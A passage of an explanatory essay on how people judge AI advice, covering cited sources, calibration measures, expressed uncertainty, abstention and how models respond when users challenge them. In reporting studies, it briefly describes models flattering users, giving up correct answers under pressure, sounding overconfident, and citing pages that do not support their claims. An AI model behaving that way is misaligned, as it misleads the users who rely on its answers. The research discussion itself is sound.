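But links also made people more confident when they saw a wrong answer, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. The researchers had found that the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, so the experiment measured the effect of good sources, and most people who opened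 one still got those questions wrong.

People read far more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page to find it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that opened in the same window. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than the system's explanation or its certainty. This held whether the system was right or wrong, and whether its certainty was high or low.

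In one study, participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone had two documents to consult, but people who received a written explanation were less likely to open both every time (55 to 57%, compared with 83% of those without one). Because everyone had the documents, the study can't show how much the documents helped. Participants were assessing claims, which is not what most people have in mind when they ask for advice.

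Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess the sources anyway, and several took statistics as a sign of quality. Any author can add statistics, so they are a poor guide to reliability.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied what leads people to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions with the chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and used a browser extension to record the pages each person visited. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links.

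People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Its tone did not affect whether they checked its answers. But when the answer was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high as with the neutral chatbot, after adjusting for other differences. Warmth did not significantly reduce their accuracy, so the finding on agreement needs to be replicated.

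Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who visited fewer. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Venezuela has the second-highest plant diversity in South America. The right answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher, so anyone looking for a page that agreed with the chatbot could easily find one.

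### When an organisation stands behind the answer

Users may also treat an organisation's name as a source. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds can reasonably assume that the airline has approved the answer. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such advisers and found few direct studies. They distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, finding the mistake and ceasing to rely on it. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their review measured reliance, but only six examined checking. So when people follow a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether those people never doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

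General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and inconsistent effects in these studies. A warning on every answer gives the woman no reason to check an answer about bupropion more carefully than one about headaches. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, but few researchers have tested them.

When an organisation backs an AI system's advice, the user can have a claim against it if the advice is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Such liability gives organisations a reason to check their systems. Compensation may return a passenger's money, but it is a much poorer remedy for a seizure caused by bad advice.

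### Trusting the institution instead of the system

Defenders of cited sources can argue that the user no longer has to trust the AI system. The system finds a page from a health service or regulator, as a librarian might, and the user relies on the institution that published it. She still depends on experts she can't assess, but she had reasons to trust them before she used a chatbot.

This works well for the list of conditions in the bupropion leaflet. Regulators have reviewed it, the manufacturer wrote it for patients, and the woman can find it in the packet without using the link. If the system misreports the list, she can see the discrepancy, so her trust in that part of the answer is warranted.

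A citation doesn't help a user check a claim if she never opens the link. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that about four in ten cited statements in Google's AI overviews had no support on the cited pages. A user who accepts one of these unsupported statements because a health service's name appears beside it is still trusting Gemini. Peng and Feng suggest that citations may act as a "stopping cue" when checking is difficult, though they haven't tested this. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links did make people less interested in asking a follow-up question.

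Links to sources can also increase experts' trust. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians saw AI recommendations split into separate claims, each linked to a guideline. The clinicians trusted these recommendations substantially more than ones with conventional explanations. This is an improvement only if they would trust the claims less when the guidelines didn't support them.

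The woman doesn't need to open every link. She should start with the one for the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong. Opening a few others at random would help her judge the rest of the answer. If 43% of cited statements lacked support and were spread evenly across answers, she would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement by checking three.

Opening the links won't show a user which studies the system left out. Suppose 20 equally good trials have tested a treatment, and six found that it helped. If a system picked three trials at random, the chance of picking three favourable ones would be under 2% (6/20 × 5/19 × 4/18). A system that looks for support can find three every time. All three citations would be real, accurate and reliable, but the user would still get the wrong impression of the evidence.

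Google's AI Overviews tend to cite different pages from those its ordinary search ranks highest. They cited only 44% of the pages among the top five search results, and relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sites. The cited pages scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small. Several pages may also repeat the same study, so more links don't necessarily mean more independent evidence.

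The woman can guard against selective citation by looking for a guideline or a systematic review, which is meant to cover all the relevant studies. A guideline also records the kind of agreement among experts that Goldman thought a novice could use. She can also ask the system for the best evidence against its answer, although it may miss the same studies again.

### Advice that goes beyond its sources

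Sometimes no institution has published the advice. An AI system might cite one leaflet for sertraline and another for bupropion, then conclude that the woman can take both at her doses. Even if each leaflet is reliable, the system has combined them itself, so she still has to trust its reasoning or ask a pharmacist to check it. The man with the job offer could not look up on any official page whether to leave his parents.

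The same difficulty arises when a system gives correct advice that experts have not yet accepted. If an AI system had recommended antibiotics for a stomach ulcer in 1984, it could have cited Marshall and Warren's paper in the *Lancet*, but almost every textbook would have contradicted it. A patient who trusted the textbooks would have rejected the better advice.

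## Expressed uncertainty and how users read it

When no published source settles a question, a system can still tell the user how sure it is. The woman taking sertraline might read that bupropion is "probably" suitable for her, or that the system is 90% confident. If such statements separated good answers from bad ones, she could, without knowing any pharmacology, act on the confident answers and take the rest to a pharmacist.

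### Two ways to be honest about doubt

An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its answers that prove correct. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers usually summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

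ECE = (*n*₁ ÷ *N*) × |*c*₁ − *a*₁| + (*n*₂ ÷ *N*) × |*c*₂ − *a*₂| + …

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* the total number of answers, *c* the group's average confidence and *a* the share of its answers that were right. For the 100 answers above, the ECE is 0.15. If the system gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 were right, the ECE would fall to 0.075, although the answers at 90% confidence would be as misleading as before.

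An adviser that says "80%" every time and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but users can't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check. The adviser lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

A second adviser is also right on 80 questions out of 100. It claims 95% confidence in 80 of its answers, and 76 of those are right. It claims 20% confidence in the other 20, and four of those are right. It is calibrated too, but a user who checks only the 20 low-confidence answers will find 16 of its 20 mistakes.

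The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the adviser was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first adviser scores 0.5 and the second 0.875.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than uniform confidence. A developer who finds that answers given with "90%" confidence are right only 75% of the time can relabel them "75%", but relabelling can't help users tell which answers are more reliable if the system is equally confident about all of them.

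### What the model's own probabilities reveal

The probabilities a language model computes as it writes contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to each option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on the multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on the trivia questions.

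Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed such measurements in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* and found that most AUCs for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85. The models they name, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, are now old. Newer models have more factual knowledge, but Yona and colleagues suspect that developers have mostly added facts without making models much better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

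A model with an AUC in this range can't avoid many mistakes by staying silent without also withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or above.

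Yona and colleagues propose that models should still give doubtful answers but label them as doubtful. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a different one. This is an easier goal than never being wrong, because it only requires the wording to match the model's internal state. But a model can repeat the same mistake consistently, as GPT-4.1 often did in Ding's tests, and even a perfect description of its confidence would not warn the user of such errors. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will remove them.

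### From probabilities to words

Users usually see a model's sentences and rarely its probabilities. Yona and colleagues report that models typically write confidently even when their internal confidence is low. One reason is that much of the text models learn from is written with authority. Another is later training on human preferences, which encourages sycophancy and tends to make models more overconfident.

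Steyvers and colleagues suggest a further reason. Once a model has stated an answer, it selects words that fit that answer, so the explanation sounds certain. They compare this to people who remember an option as better than it was after choosing it.

Training a model to express the right amount of doubt is hard because that amount depends on what the model knows at the time. A training example whose correct reply is "I don't know" will teach false doubt if the model does know. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its doubts would then sound sincere but have little to do with whether it knew the answer.

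### From words to the user's estimate

Steyvers and colleagues also tested how users interpret the models' wording. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones, not far above guessing. Much of the information in the models' probabilities therefore did not reach them.

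Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the overestimate is probably smaller in ordinary use. That choice doesn't explain as easily why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities had a much higher AUC on the same questions.

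In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People responded sensibly, becoming more confident as the phrases became more certain. But longer explanations also made them more confident, without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates were better calibrated in these cases and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up a better answer or asked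 someone.

### Confidence that people read into a machine

People also attribute confidence to a system that hasn't expressed any. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with a total of 506 participants. In the basic version, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and guessed how confident it was. The researchers described the agent as either another person or a robot, but generated its choices and response times in the same way for both. Participants consistently thought the robot was more confident.

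The same thing happened with general-knowledge questions, though the difference was smaller for emotion recognition. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated what participants believed about the agents' abilities, and the results indicated that these beliefs caused the illusion. Someone who expects AI to be good at a task may therefore think it is certain of an answer even when the answer doesn't express certainty.

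Participants also thought agents were more confident when they answered quickly, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that people trusted an algorithm less when it took longer, but did not trust a person less for being slow.

A human adviser who hesitates is often in doubt. A chatbot may be slow because its servers are busy, or because it is reasoning at greater length, which may improve the answer. A user who prefers quick replies could therefore trust the less careful of two systems. But Colombatto and Fleming's experiments mostly measured how confident an agent seemed, and a user can think an adviser is very confident but wrong.

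### From the estimate to the decision

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied how stated confidence affects decisions. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI system labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The system was right on half the puzzles.

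On eight puzzles the confidence label was accurate, high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven the label was misleading, with high and low reversed, and on the other five the system expressed medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% interval, 18 to 23) on the puzzles with accurate labels, but by only 2 (0 to 4) on those with misleading ones. Participants tended to follow wrong advice when the system sounded sure and to reject right advice when it sounded unsure.

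Fregosi and colleagues call the good labels "calibrated", but these labels were high whenever the advice was right and low whenever it was wrong, which is perfect discrimination. No real system discriminates perfectly, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller. All participants also saw the good labels on the same eight puzzles, which may have differed from the others in difficulty.

Participants rated highly confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label was reliable made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Training a system on such ratings would reward it for sounding confident.

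### When the system declines to answer

The film experiments showed that access to AI can make people less willing to say "I don't know", but the system itself could also decline to answer. Suppose a system is right on 80 questions out of 100. If it declines 20 questions and would have been wrong on 12 of them, 72 of its remaining 80 answers are right, or 90%. If it picks the 20 questions at random, it is still right only 80% of the time on average. A user who sees only that the system sometimes declines can't tell whether it declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong or declines at random.

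*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how an AI system's declining to answer affects people's acceptance of the advice it does give. The analysis included 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Participants chose an option, saw the AI system's response and could then change their choice. One group always got advice. The other was told that the system gave recommendations only when it judged them beneficial, and saw "No advice available" for two of the decisions. Neither group learned which choices were right.

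The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Accepted advice from a system that always answered | Accepted advice from a system that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice on participants' willingness to correct a poor choice when the system advised it differed significantly between self-described experts and less confident participants. The fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Among the experts, withholding advice seems to have prevented a fall. Before any advice was withheld, experts with either system were about equally likely to correct a poor choice on its advice. Experts who kept getting advice then became less willing to do so, while those whose system withheld advice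 did not.

Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears experts out, because they have to compare each recommendation with their own opinion. Experts whose system sometimes declined to give advice did report less mental effort. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the increase must have another cause.

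The system withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound. Withholding advice was therefore no evidence that the system was more reliable, but the experts still became more receptive to it. This did them no harm here, and exploratory results suggest that it improved their final choices. A developer could produce the same effect with a mediocre system by making it withhold advice at random a few times and describing this as good judgement. The experiment also does not show how people react to a system that withholds advice because it is unsure, which might help the less confident users more.

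### Telling the system that it is wrong

A user who doubts an answer can also challenge it and see whether the system stands by it. A person who knows a subject will usually defend a correct answer and reconsider a weak one. The test works on an AI system only if the system also backs down more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose the woman is 80% confident in an answer and tells the system that it is mistaken. The table shows how confident she should be in the original answer afterwards.

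| How often the system backs down | If it stands firm | If it backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never happens | 80% |
| 40% of the time, whether right or wrong | 80% | 80% |
| Never | 80% | Never happens |
| 10% of the time when right, 60% when wrong | 90% | 40% |

Only the last system's response to pressure helps her judge whether its answer was right. A system that gives in to any pressure would have given in whether its answer was right or wrong, so she learns nothing from its response. A system that never gives in is equally uninformative, though it may sound more impressive. The same reasoning applies to Goldman's follower who agrees with the guru regardless of the truth.

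In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (September 2026) studied how 14 models respond to challenges. Each model answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. The researchers then objected to its answers with prepared remarks, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Some remarks questioned the evidence or the model's right to give advice. Another model classified the 32,340 resulting replies.

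The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Human coders often disagreed about whether a claim had been kept or softened. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. More capable models were not reliably firmer.

The tone of a reply was a poor guide to whether the model had changed its answer. In 85% of replies, the models apologised, praised the user or otherwise signalled agreement. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but in 58.7% of those the model kept its original claim, so a user who reads "I apologise" as an admission of error will often be mistaken.

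The study doesn't show whether backing down signals error, because the researchers raised the same objections to right and wrong answers. They checked correctness only for factual questions, and about 96% of those answers were right, leaving few wrong ones to compare. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work by Laban and colleagues (2024), in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?" Accuracy fell by 17% on average, so those models were evidently giving up many correct answers. Current models may be steadier, but "are you sure?" remains a weak test unless the user knows how her system reacts to it.

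She can partly test this by challenging answers she has already verified. If the leaflet confirms what the system told her about a side effect, she can reply that the answer is completely false. If the system then changes its answer, she should also disregard the changes it makes when she challenges it on other questions. If it keeps its answer through several such tests, a later change is more informative, though she would also need to see how it responds when she challenges an answer she knows is wrong.

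A challenge to an AI system's answer is more useful if it includes a reason, such as a past seizure, because the reason is information that should affect the answer. Saying only "that's wrong" conveys the user's displeasure but gives the system nothing else to work with.

### General hedges and specific doubts

When Alnasser and colleagues challenged health advice, the models deferred to an outside authority, often a doctor, in 57% of their replies. Each deferral may be sensible, but if a system defers whenever someone objects, users can't tell from this which answers they most need to check with a doctor.

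This is part of a broader objection to expressed uncertainty. A layperson asks for advice because she doesn't know what to do, and an answer full of "may", "possibly" and "consult a professional" leaves her no better off. If every answer carries the same warning, she learns to skip it. If she takes it seriously, she may reject good advice, as people did in the logic puzzles. Yona and colleagues agree that uniform hedging gives no signal, even when it is calibrated. They suggest attaching doubt to particular details, such as a date or a line of code, and leaving the rest unhedged.

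When a system gives advice, a useful expression of doubt also includes what would change the recommendation. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 women, the system would have been perfectly calibrated if it had claimed 97.5% confidence each time. But its answer was right for 99% of the 980 women who had never had a seizure and only 25% of the 20 who had left out a past seizure. If the system had said "this depends on whether you have ever had a seizure", each woman could have worked out which group she was in.

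A single confidence figure can't do this because, as Yona and colleagues point out, a model may be unsure for different reasons. What the woman should do depends on the reason.

| Why the system is unsure | What it might say | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| She has left something out | "This depends on whether you have ever had a seizure" | Tell it, and ask again |
| It may have a fact wrong | "I'm not certain of the maximum dose" | Look in the leaflet |
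| The research is thin | "Few studies cover people on your other medicines" | Ask a pharmacist how much this matters |
| The choice depends on her priorities | "This depends on how much poor sleep would bother you" | Decide for herself |

Specific doubts can also mislead. If the system questions only the dose, the woman may check the dose and assume that everything else is sound, but a system that has overlooked the seizure risk will express no doubt about it. The system may also have learned to produce doubts that sound specific but don't reflect what it is unsure about. She should therefore start by checking what the system doubts, and still compare her history with the full list in the leaflet.

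None of these experiments compared specific doubts with general ones, so we don't yet know how much specific doubts improve users' decisions. The case for them is still fairly strong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who could tell that an answer was doubtful didn't do any better, because they had nothing to replace it with. If the AI system tells the user which fact to supply or look up, she has a way to get a better answer.

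The man with the job offer can't do much with a statement that the system is 70% confident he should go. Checking calibration means comparing confidence with the share of answers that prove correct, and nobody can count how often such recommendations were correct. The system can give a meaningful figure for some of the facts, such as whether his partner could work on his visa. For the rest, knowing which facts would change its advice would help him more than a percentage. If one of them is his father's health, he can ask his father's doctor how likely it is to get worse.
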